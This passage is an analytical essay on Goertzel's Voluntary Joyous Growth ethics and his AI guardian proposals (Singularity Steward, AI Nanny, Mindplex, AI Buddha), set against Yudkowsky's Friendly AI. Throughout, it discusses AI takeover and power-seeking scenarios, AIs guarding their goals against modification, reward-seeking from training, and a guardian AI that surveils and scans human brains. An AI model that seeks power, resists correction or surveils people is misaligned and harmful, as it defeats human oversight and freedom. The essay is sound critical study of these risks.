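3. Among abstract principles, those closest to universal attractors are the most likely to survive.
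4. "Be nice to humans" is too concrete and humaneness is too messy, but Voluntary Joyous Growth is both abstract and close to a universal attractor.

Goertzel concludes that Voluntary Joyous Growth "might well make it" through the Transcension but humaneness would not. An earlier version was more conciliatory. On 2 February he told the SL4 list that Friendly AI was a reasonably good ethical system, but that an AI's ethics would stay stable only if they were also grounded in Joyous Growth.

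Yudkowsky saw no reason why a well-designed AI should lose its goals. He wrote that a self-modifying AI with a constant utility function (a fixed way of scoring outcomes) won't let anyone tamper with that function, because it judges each proposed change by its current goals. An AI that wants to be Friendly will therefore want to stay Friendly, since it can foresee that an unfriendly successor would do things it now rejects.

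The same reasoning implies that an AI would keep even a trivial goal. In an SL4 exchange of 15 February, Keith Henson and Yudkowsky discussed an AI that turns everything in sight into paperclips. Yudkowsky appears to have written that it could learn all it needed for the task while "the target is constant". Henson thought that such an AI might consider what paperclips are for and move on to report covers or magnetic media. But an AI that valued paperclips for their own sake, rather than for their use, would have no reason to switch.

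If Yudkowsky is right, abstractness makes little difference, because an AI would guard a concrete goal just as carefully. But his argument covers only an AI that judges changes to itself by a definite goal, and Goertzel was building a system with looser goals. *Novamente goal system*, an SL4 message of March 2002, raises the possibility that an evolving Novamente would keep a human idea of Friendliness only through constant contact with Friendly humans. People who often talk to each other tend to share definitions, and without that contact the AI's definition might slowly change. Yudkowsky would advise against building such a system, since he lists probabilistic self-modification without a fixed target among the easier ways to wipe out the human species.

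Even a perfectly stable goal can go wrong, as Yudkowsky explained in an online chat that Metaqualia posted to SL4 on 27 May. A young AI with the goal of producing smiles might make people happy, but a superintelligence with the same goal might fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. Abstract principles are especially prone to this problem because many different things can satisfy them. Goertzel expects joy, growth and choice to begin with human meanings and to gain "other, related groundings" as the Transcension proceeds, but if the words come to refer to different things, the principles may survive only in name.

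Goertzel offers no evidence for the second premise beyond a "strong feeling". He says that nobody really knows how goal systems behave under repeated self-modification, and he is "betting" that experiments on simple self-modifying AIs will prove him right. His examples also confuse abstractness with simplicity. "Don't eat yellow snow" is concrete but simple, while humaneness is complicated but not especially concrete. Voluntary Joyous Growth isn't very simple either. It needs weights for its three values, and if Goertzel is right, an AI should lose details like exact weights. By the same reasoning, "Maximize growth" should outlast the full principle because it is simpler, but it doesn't protect humans.

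The way AI systems acquire traits in training bears only indirectly on Goertzel's hunch that general principles outlast specific ones. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm strengthens behaviour that earns reward. More varied training might favour strategies that work across many environments, which would be a little like what Goertzel had in mind, but one such strategy is to seek reward, and that is not what he hoped would survive. Also, an outside algorithm changes the model in training, whereas an AI rewriting itself would choose the changes and could refuse any that threatened its goals.

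The fourth premise has little force against extrapolated volition. Humaneness may be messy, but an AI doesn't have to store all its details in its goal system. In the May chat Yudkowsky described an invariant, meaning something that stays the same through every rewrite, that "flows through the mathematically poorly specified humans". The AI would hold an abstract instruction to find out what people would want, and the details would stay in human brains. He thought that keeping such an invariant stable was "relatively straightforward" in theory, and that the hard part was finding one that did not wipe out humanity. So a goal can be abstract and still be about humans. Goertzel's argument works better against an AI with a long list of human values, which Yudkowsky was not proposing.

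### Growth and the nature of the universe

The third premise draws partly on Jef Allbright, who argued on SL4 that growth fits the ethics the universe already seems to follow, because the universe grows. In a message that Smigrodzki quoted on 3 February, Goertzel interpreted Allbright as suggesting that people get their standard for judging ethical systems from "the universe itself".

Goertzel makes a similar case for choice and joy. He argues that strong wills evolved from weaker ones and survived because they were strong, and that if humans can feel deeper joy than pigs or trilobites, then evolution has moved towards joy, and joyful creatures produce more joyful creatures.

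But natural selection also produced pain and fear, and creatures that suffer produce more creatures that suffer, so by this reasoning suffering is an attractor too. Goertzel acknowledges that universal attractors may contradict each other and that he doesn't know which would prevail.

It is also doubtful that we can learn much from the history of life about a single mind that edits itself. In January 2004 Yudkowsky argued on SL4 that noticeable selection pressure requires many conditions at once, including limited resources, frequent death and many generations. Perry Metzger disagreed, replying that slight advantages add up and that companies and investment strategies evolve without genes. If Yudkowsky was right, evolution is a poor guide to what superintelligences will value. On Metzger's view, selection would continue but would favour whatever competes best, which need not include joy or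 respect for others' choices.

Goertzel himself gives the clearest example of a principle that is durable but not good, which is the lust for power of a "Megalomaniac AI". Some people feared that any sufficiently powerful AI would seize all the processing power in the universe. Goertzel attributes this fear mainly to anthropomorphism and thinks that someone would probably have to program the lust for power into an AI. But he concedes that it would then quite likely persist, because it is "robustly simple-yet-abstract". He is reassured that few starting points lead to such an AI. That is open to doubt, since an AI devoted to growth would have a reason to acquire matter and energy even if it didn't love power for its own sake.

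Goertzel says that being an attractor does not make a principle logically correct, but he later proposes that, all else equal, ethical principles are better if they harmonise with the attractors that guide the universe. He gives no further reason to think that being an attractor makes a principle good. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that, among principles people already think good, they might as well prefer the ones most likely to last.

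Goertzel takes the idea of harmony furthest when he complains that Friendly AI resists the replacement of the old by the new. He sees a "quixotic nobility" in this resistance, but contrasts it with Nietzsche's idea of a good death, in which a mature mind chooses when and how to die. The "Tao of Speciecide" would be the wisdom of a species that recognises its natural end and chooses to end itself gracefully.

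He follows this with a disclaimer that he is being intentionally outrageous. He does not want the human race to annihilate itself for any reason, would never act against his own species, and wrote the passage to counter what he considers too much emphasis on preserving humans. But he does say seriously that he doesn't know whether humanity's survival is best "in a general sense". The death he imagines is voluntary, and he thinks compassion would allow it if a species wanted it. Members of a species may disagree, however, and he does not say what should happen to those who refuse.

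### The later dispute

In the May document, Yudkowsky tried to discourage speculation about what extrapolated volition would decide by barring SL4 members from arguing about it unless they had donated to SIAI. Ten dollars bought 48 hours of argument, $200 bought a year, and $1,000 bought the right to argue until the Singularity. Members could still point out problems and discuss the technical side without donating. He thought moral argument was so enjoyable that it kept people from the harder work of finding out how to make any AI Friendly.

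Metaqualia found the technical side easier to understand than its reputation suggested. In a message of 27 May, Metaqualia restated Yudkowsky's chat line by line in plain English and asked why such material needed to be labelled "beyond human comprehension". In Metaqualia's version, the AI's goal was whatever goals human brains contain, "if we knew what that goal content was".

Goertzel kept looking for values that did not depend on humans. In his October 2004 essay *Universal Ethics*, he sought an ethical core that goes beyond any particular species or type of mind.

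In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), Goertzel rejected the claim that anyone who built AGI without a theory of Friendliness would probably end the human race. He accepted that AGI might threaten humanity's existence. But he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument for the stronger claim. He offered to revise the post if someone sent him one, and in the meantime tried to piece the argument together himself.

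Goertzel took up the question again in 2012 with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute. They disagreed about method as well as about AI. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser asked whether Goertzel had reason to reject the laws of logic, probability theory and decision theory. Goertzel, who had once tweeted a line by William S. Burroughs calling rational thought a failed experiment, replied that he didn't agree with the line.

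In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Muehlhauser argued that a superhuman AGI would almost certainly steer the world towards something other than what humans want, because human wants are "complex and fragile". He said a machine whose final goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis would just be very good at solving it, by whatever means necessary. Goertzel answered that Muehlhauser was relying on a much stronger meaning of "convergent" than the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that AIs with very different final goals would converge on some of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. The disagreement was close to the one about the Megalomaniac AI, since a goal can be useful to many kinds of AI without every AI pursuing it.

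Other writers developed both halves of the institute's case. Muehlhauser and Helm warned that a self-improving AI with goals unlike ours could be disastrous, and they favoured basing its goals on what people would want under ideal conditions, much as Yudkowsky had proposed. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* argues that people able to build human-level AI could give it an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for superintelligence. If so, an AI's high intelligence would be no reason to presume that it is moral.

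The fact that people could start an AI with almost any goal counts against anyone who expects intelligence to bring good values with it. It is less decisive against Goertzel, who never denied that someone could build a Megalomaniac AI. He was arguing about which goals would survive in an AI that kept rewriting itself, and the range of possible starting goals does not settle that.

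## Two strategies: a self-improving AI or an AI guardian

Somebody may destroy humanity before anyone builds an AI, whatever goals the AI would keep. Goertzel thinks that a molecular assembler (a machine that builds things molecule by molecule) or an advanced genetic engineering lab would be profoundly dangerous in the hands of unreliable humans. Eventually it may become so easy for a "moderately intelligent human" to wipe out life on Earth that someone does it.

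Goertzel looks to AGI for protection, partly because it is his own field. He also expects AGI to transform every other technology once it exists, and other technologies to lead to AGI if they come first. Nanotechnology would provide the hardware, and a detailed understanding of the brain would let people copy human intelligence into software and then improve on it.

### Six responses to the danger

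Goertzel lists six things that people could do:

1. Renounce advanced technology.
2. Change culture and psychology so that people have less of an impulse to destroy.
3. Develop technological and cultural safeguards against abuse.
4. Weaken the destructive impulse by altering human genes or brains.
5. Build AGIs that are less destructively irrational than humans, and let them take charge of the other radical technologies.
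6. Build AGIs that are smarter than humans but do not seek to improve themselves, and have them keep dangerous technology out of human hands.

He gives the last three the best chance of success. He finds safeguards somewhat plausible and is highly sceptical of renunciation and cultural change.

Goertzel argues that renunciation would fail because each step forward brings benefits that most people want, and a few abstainers would not alter the course of technology. He thinks it more likely that radical Luddites would force everyone to give up technology by destroying civilisation. In *Nine Ways*, he and Joel Pitt made a similar case against government bans. After an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that convinces the public that human-level AI is coming, any country that banned the research would fall behind those that continued. Secret AI projects would be harder to detect than nuclear tests.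 A ban would also be hard to define, because no clear line separates early AGI from the AI in search engines and trading systems.

Goertzel's doubts about cultural change are partly personal. He writes that he was raised among Marxists and finds it hard to be optimistic about the "perfectibility of humanity" through education or social engineering. He thinks that dishonesty, violence and paranoia come from human biology. Changing the biology might work, but too many people would refuse. By contrast, a small group could build an AGI and change the world even if most people disliked the idea. This argument is awkward for Goertzel because choice is one of his three ultimate values.

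A single failure of safeguards could be fatal. Nuclear weapons are relatively easy to control because fissile material is hard to obtain, but the next dangerous technology may not depend on anything so scarce. Goertzel thinks that general safeguards would require a worldwide police state, and that rebels would find ways around even that. He can imagine safeguards working only if a limited class of people kept the most advanced technology for themselves and used it to monitor everyone else. He suspects they would need an AGI to do the monitoring, so his third response becomes a version of his sixth.

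### The Singularity Steward

Goertzel calls this guardian "AI Big Brother" or, more politely, the Singularity Steward. Its goal would be to preserve human life roughly as it is, with improvements such as longer lives and less disease and starvation. It would be smarter than humans in at least some ways but would depend on them to survive. It would search surveillance data for people plotting against the established order or moving towards dangerous technologies.

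Goertzel insists that a Steward need not control people's thoughts and actions as the rulers do in Orwell's *1984*. It would only have to stop actions that seriously endangered humanity's existence. But he also suggests that it might scan every human brain in real time to prevent thoughts of murder, and even of developing molecular assemblers or self-modifying AI. In extreme cases, it might alter the brains of rebellious AGI researchers. This seems to be thought control too, though it would forbid fewer thoughts.

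The Steward would put Cautious Developmentalism into practice. It would work with selected scientists to study Transcension technologies very slowly, and it would be hard-wired to allow a move towards a Transcension only if both it and the vast majority of humans agreed. In the most extreme version, people alive today would set up this arrangement and leave the decision to later generations.

Life under the Steward could be pleasant. Goertzel imagines cheap power and food, good medicine, and small city-states in which like-minded people live as they choose. Growth would continue in harmless fields such as mathematics, music and art. He compares this world to the one in Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, in which a swarm of robots looks after humanity. The robots place infinite value on human happiness but none on human will, which Goertzel considers a flaw of those robots rather than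 of guardians in general. A Steward could value free will as much as happiness, or more, and interfere only to prevent a catastrophe. Even so, people's freedom would depend on how readily the Steward judged something to be a catastrophic risk.

Goertzel thinks a power bloc pursuing its own interests is most likely to build the Steward. He sees two ways to get a better one. The world's cultures and political systems could become more rational and ethical, or a relatively small group with good intentions, perhaps a team of scientists or a group inside the United Nations, could build the Steward and put it into operation. He had already called cultural change very unlikely to succeed, so his proposal depends mostly on the small group. Yet at the end of the essay he says he does not want a "tiny research team" to choose the principle that guides the Transcension. A group that designed the Steward's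 goals would have made much of that choice.

### The AI Nanny

The guardian did not appeal to Goertzel in 2004 because it clashed with his values. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) wrote that he had come "gradually and reluctantly" to think that a guardian might be the best solution. He compared it to government, which he also considers odious but necessary.

The AI Nanny would control a huge force of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance. It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would block any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. Goertzel would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also have to stay open to the suggestion that it had misunderstood its instructions.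 Within 200 years it would hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

The time limit is the main change from the Steward, which could in principle rule forever. One premise of Goertzel's argument was that a permanent or very long block on new technology is undesirable. His journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), considers both a guardian designed to delay the Singularity and one designed to prevent it "eternally".

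The handover date could arrive before there is anything safe to hand over to. If nobody has worked out how to launch a good Singularity within 200 years, Goertzel suggests running the Nanny for another couple of centuries. If someone works it out after 20 years, he accepts that people might have to wait another 180, since they would be living well and not dying. He answers only "Oops" to the possibility that someone discovers a fatal flaw just after the Nanny takes over.

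He also considers whether the developers might secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. He says they would have a reason not to, because anyone who suspected a secret password might capture and torture them for it. But suspicion alone would prompt the torture, so innocent developers would face the same danger. He also suggests an open, international and democratic project, which is more promising because outsiders could check the code.

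### Is a guardian easier to build?

Goertzel's case for the guardian depends heavily on the claim that it would be easier to build than a self-improving AI that stays good. In 2004 he called building a guardian "a much easier problem!" because designers would only have to make a machine somewhat smarter than humans and keep it stable. In the 2011 article he added that anyone who creates something massively more intelligent than themselves faces an almost irreducible uncertainty. When someone told him that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving Friendly AI, he found the claim "wholly implausible".

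But the Steward still needs some capacity for self-improvement. Goertzel says that it should want to become more intelligent only when it faces an external threat, such as an alien invasion. Its designers would therefore have to give it the means to improve itself and make sure that its goals survived the process, which is the problem the Steward was supposed to avoid. A superior AI built by rebels could be as threatening as an alien fleet, and is more likely. Without the exception, the first superior AI that escaped the Steward's notice would outmatch it.

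Goertzel replies that nobody would get that far. He compares the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps, and suggests that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. This is reasonable, because a guardian can stop a project early without being able to outthink the finished product. It also makes the Nanny much more capable than the 2004 Steward, which was to be only "a bit smarter than humans". Goertzel also assumes that people will need less and less intelligence and fewer resources to do great damage. A guardian whose intelligence barely changed would therefore have to catch smaller and cheaper projects every decade, and would eventually have to improve itself or forbid more and more.

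The guardian also has to be built before a more intelligent AI is. In *The Singularity*, a reply to a symposium that included Goertzel's paper, the philosopher David Chalmers objected that a Nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time the Nanny was ready, someone would probably have built an ordinary AI one level higher, making the Nanny obsolete. A vast, coordinated effort might avoid this, but Chalmers doubted that this was feasible, and thought that a single rogue project could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried to build a Nanny. He still considered the idea worth taking seriously.

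This objection is compatible with Goertzel's claim, because a Nanny could be easier to build than a self-improving AI that is reliably good, but harder than one that is not. In *Nine Ways*, Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that it was "unclear" whether a Nanny would be easier to create than an "unpredictably and dramatically self-improving" AI. They imagined two rival teams with separate versions of the same code, one building a Nanny and the other rushing towards a Singularity. To win, the Nanny team would need far more resources or a long head start, however difficult a safe self-improving AI might be.

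It is also doubtful that the guardian avoids much of the Friendly AI problem. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a Friendly AI. Goertzel's own list of requirements supports them. To know what a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it, the Nanny would have to predict what better-informed people would want, which is a modest version of Yudkowsky's extrapolation. Goertzel admits that nobody can specify the Nanny's goals perfectly. He relies on it being open to correction, but concedes that it might misinterpret the instruction to accept correction too.

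Goertzel is more confident that the Nanny would not turn into a dictator. He attributes this fear to anthropomorphism, as he does with the Megalomaniac AI. Like Yudkowsky, he sees no reason why a machine designed to pursue certain goals would change them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that advanced AIs would tend to seek resources and protect themselves. Goertzel replies that this applies mainly to AIs competing with rough equals, and the Nanny would have none. But the Nanny's orders are to prevent any equal from emerging for 200 years, which gives it a good reason to gather power before one appears.

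### The Global Brain Mindplex

A guardian also needs good judgement, and in 2004 Goertzel proposed to get it from humanity as a whole. He drew on the idea of a "Global Brain", that people and computers linked by communication technology may come to form a distributed mind more intelligent than any of its members. Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen and others had written about this idea, and Goertzel called such a mind a "mindplex". In his version, an AGI collects the thoughts of people all over the world, combines them into deeper ones and returns the results. People respond with new thoughts, and the cycle repeats.

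The Global Brain excited Goertzel in the late 1990s, but he later lost some of his enthusiasm because it seemed tame compared with a full Transcension. By 2004 he saw it as a possible Steward that would advocate Voluntary Joyous Growth while holding off a premature Transcension. It might also help people create the rational and ethical institutions they had never managed to create by themselves.

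Consulting everybody is better than leaving the guardian's judgement to its programmers. But Goertzel rejected humaneness as a guide partly because most people share beliefs he considers delusions, and a machine that gathers their thoughts would gather the delusions too. He must be relying on the AGI to filter them out, in which case the AGI's own values matter more than the collective ones. The design is also in tension with the Steward's purpose. The Steward was easy to build because it stayed the same. The Mindplex is supposed to produce ever "grander and more profound" thoughts, and it could hardly do this for long without changing its view of what it was protecting.

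Goertzel and Pitt later proposed a method of combining people's values that leaves more to people. Those with opposing views would explore possible futures together in detail, as negotiators had done in South Africa at the end of apartheid, perhaps with an AGI as moderator. The aim was a new set of values, called Coherent Blended Volition, that kept the essentials of each view rather than averaging them. Everyone would have to agree that enough of their own view had survived, so religious believers could insist on keeping the faith that Goertzel had wanted to exclude in 2004.

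The Global Brain has since become even more central to Goertzel's thinking. In his later book *The Consciousness Explosion*, he predicts that a network of humans, early AGIs and narrower AI systems, rather than any single machine, will reach superintelligence.

### Building an AI Buddha

Goertzel's alternative to Big Brother is an "AI Buddha", a self-improving AI that follows Voluntary Joyous Growth. Its makers would teach it ethics and design its mind to suit the values they taught.

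Goertzel compares teaching the AI to raising a child. Teachers would set an example, interact with the young AI and scold it when it behaved badly, but they could also study and modify its "brain". They would have to teach specific ethical systems as well as abstract principles, because an infant mind cannot learn from abstractions alone.

*Nine Ways* developed this into a curriculum. Goertzel and Pitt linked ethical understanding to six kinds of memory. For example, a mind judges a new situation by recalling similar episodes, and acquires ethical habits through imitation and practice. In their curriculum, an AI should learn to share with its peers before it studies the nature of justice. Goertzel and Pitt planned to try this with game characters controlled by OpenCog, their open-source AGI project, and taught by human players. At the time, the characters' main goals were needs such as energy,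 certainty and company, and the two had not chosen these goals to promote friendliness.

The design of the mind is the more unusual part of the proposal. Goertzel wants joy, growth and choice "woven all through the system's operations" rather than given to it as top-level orders. In Novamente, he and his colleagues could reward processes for creating concepts that contain a lot of pattern earlier concepts lacked, which represents growth, and for creating concepts that tend to give the system positive feelings when it thinks about them, which represents joy. They could also steer the system's reasoning towards surprising conclusions and ones it expected to go along with its own happiness.

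These rewards would produce a mind that enjoys having new ideas. Such a mind might be good to have, but nothing in the mechanism makes it care whether anyone else is happy. The rewards might also make it worse at moral reasoning. If Novamente preferred lines of thought that it associated with its own happiness, it might pay too little attention to unpleasant truths, such as the harm it was doing to others.

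Goertzel thinks Novamente's architecture builds in the value of choice, because its many semi-autonomous agents each make their own decisions within limits set by the whole. But a mind whose parts make their own choices need not respect the choices of anyone outside it. Companies consist of people who make their own decisions, and some companies treat their customers very badly. Software agents also need not want anything, so giving them freedom of action may just be an efficient way to organise a program. If Novamente did draw a lesson about humans from its own structure, it might be that individuals may choose only within limits set by a larger system, which would suit an AI Big Brother at least as well as an AI Buddha.

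Goertzel also proposes a "Universal Mind Simulator", an AI with sub-units that study and simulate the other minds in the universe. A Mindplex merges people's thoughts, whereas the Simulator would model each mind as an individual, and he sees no reason why one AI couldn't do both. He says this structure would implicitly orient the AI towards respecting all minds. But an AI needs to know what people want both to respect their wishes and to manipulate them. Goertzel finds the AI Buddha more appealing than AI Big Brother but "even more risky".

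By 2012 Goertzel trusted explicit goals more. He and Pitt recommended that an AI have stable top goals, derive its other goals from them, and devote much but not all of its activity to pursuing them. They warned that its other processes might still lead it to act against these goals. They also wanted the first stages of self-improvement to go slowly and involve many people, since an AI that rewrote itself in isolation would be more likely to go astray.

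### Lie, persuade or impose

Goertzel thinks that a Transcension is much more likely to succeed if more people accept it. Someone who wants a particular kind of Transcension should ask whether another kind would be nearly as good and far more popular. His example is a Transcension based on Voluntary Joyous Growth that also makes every effort to let people continue their present lives on Earth. To use made-up numbers, if failure is worth zero, an outcome worth 100 with a 20% chance of success has an expected value of 20, while a compromise worth 90 with a 30% chance has an expected value of 27. So even an enthusiast for rapid change has a reason to adopt some of the caution of Cautious Developmentalism.

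Goertzel does not expect the compromise to win everyone over. He notes that the US government had outlawed hallucinogens and many kinds of stem cell research, and that lawsuits had plagued Alcor, a company that preserves people's bodies at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them. More seriously, he doubts that anyone can guarantee what will happen after a Transcension, including whether people could go on living as they do now. Advocates of a Transcension then have three options: lie and promise the guarantee anyway, try to convince people that the rewards justify the risk, or go ahead against most people's will.

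Goertzel chooses persuasion because it respects people's choices. He is optimistic that it will work, since people have eventually embraced nearly all technologies, often after early scepticism. But people usually came to accept new technologies by watching others use them, and those who disliked them could often avoid them. Nobody can watch a trial run of a Transcension or easily stay out of one. A majority vote would not give him everyone's consent, and he does not say what should happen if the majority remains unconvinced.

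### The plan

The essay ends with a procedure for choosing between the two strategies:

1. Research AI below the human level, along with other Transcension technologies, as quickly and carefully as possible.
2. Present the findings to the public, and educate as many people as possible so that they can judge for themselves.
3. If self-modifying AGI then seems too dangerous, build a Steward, perhaps in the form of a Mindplex, and continue Transcension research very slowly.
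4. If its dangers seem acceptable compared with the alternatives, build AGIs as fast as possible, teach them the chosen ethics and embody the chosen principles in their design.

"In either case: Hope for the best!" he adds.

The plan's merit is that it gathers evidence before committing to a strategy. Goertzel says, for example, that experiments suggesting self-modifying AIs tend to become power-hungry would favour the Steward. Experiments could also test his hunch about abstract principles. But he admits that they will be of limited value, because a Transcension makes all earlier expectations obsolete. Even if small systems kept their goals through many rewrites, that might be little evidence that a vastly larger one would.

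Goertzel sets no threshold for danger. People are to choose the Steward if they find self-modifying AGI "too scary", and the self-improving AI if they find its dangers acceptable relative to others. A 10% risk of extinction could easily meet both conditions if the risk from nanotechnology or engineered organisms were higher. The plan also includes no test of whether the Steward is safe enough, although a failed Steward with worldwide surveillance could itself be a catastrophe.

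Goertzel also leaves open who would make the decision. He says Bill Hibbard favoured an American-style democratic process for choosing the guiding principle, but Goertzel isn't sure this is the best approach and defers the question to another essay. Without an answer, the team that finishes its AI first could decide for everyone, whatever the public has concluded.

Goertzel wants the research done before humans master nanotechnology and radical genetic engineering. He and Pitt later gave a different reason for starting early. They argued that computers and programming tools keep improving, so the same ideas about AGI would take longer to turn into working systems at that time than ten or twenty years later. They hoped an early start would keep progress slow enough for people to revise their ethical theories along the way.
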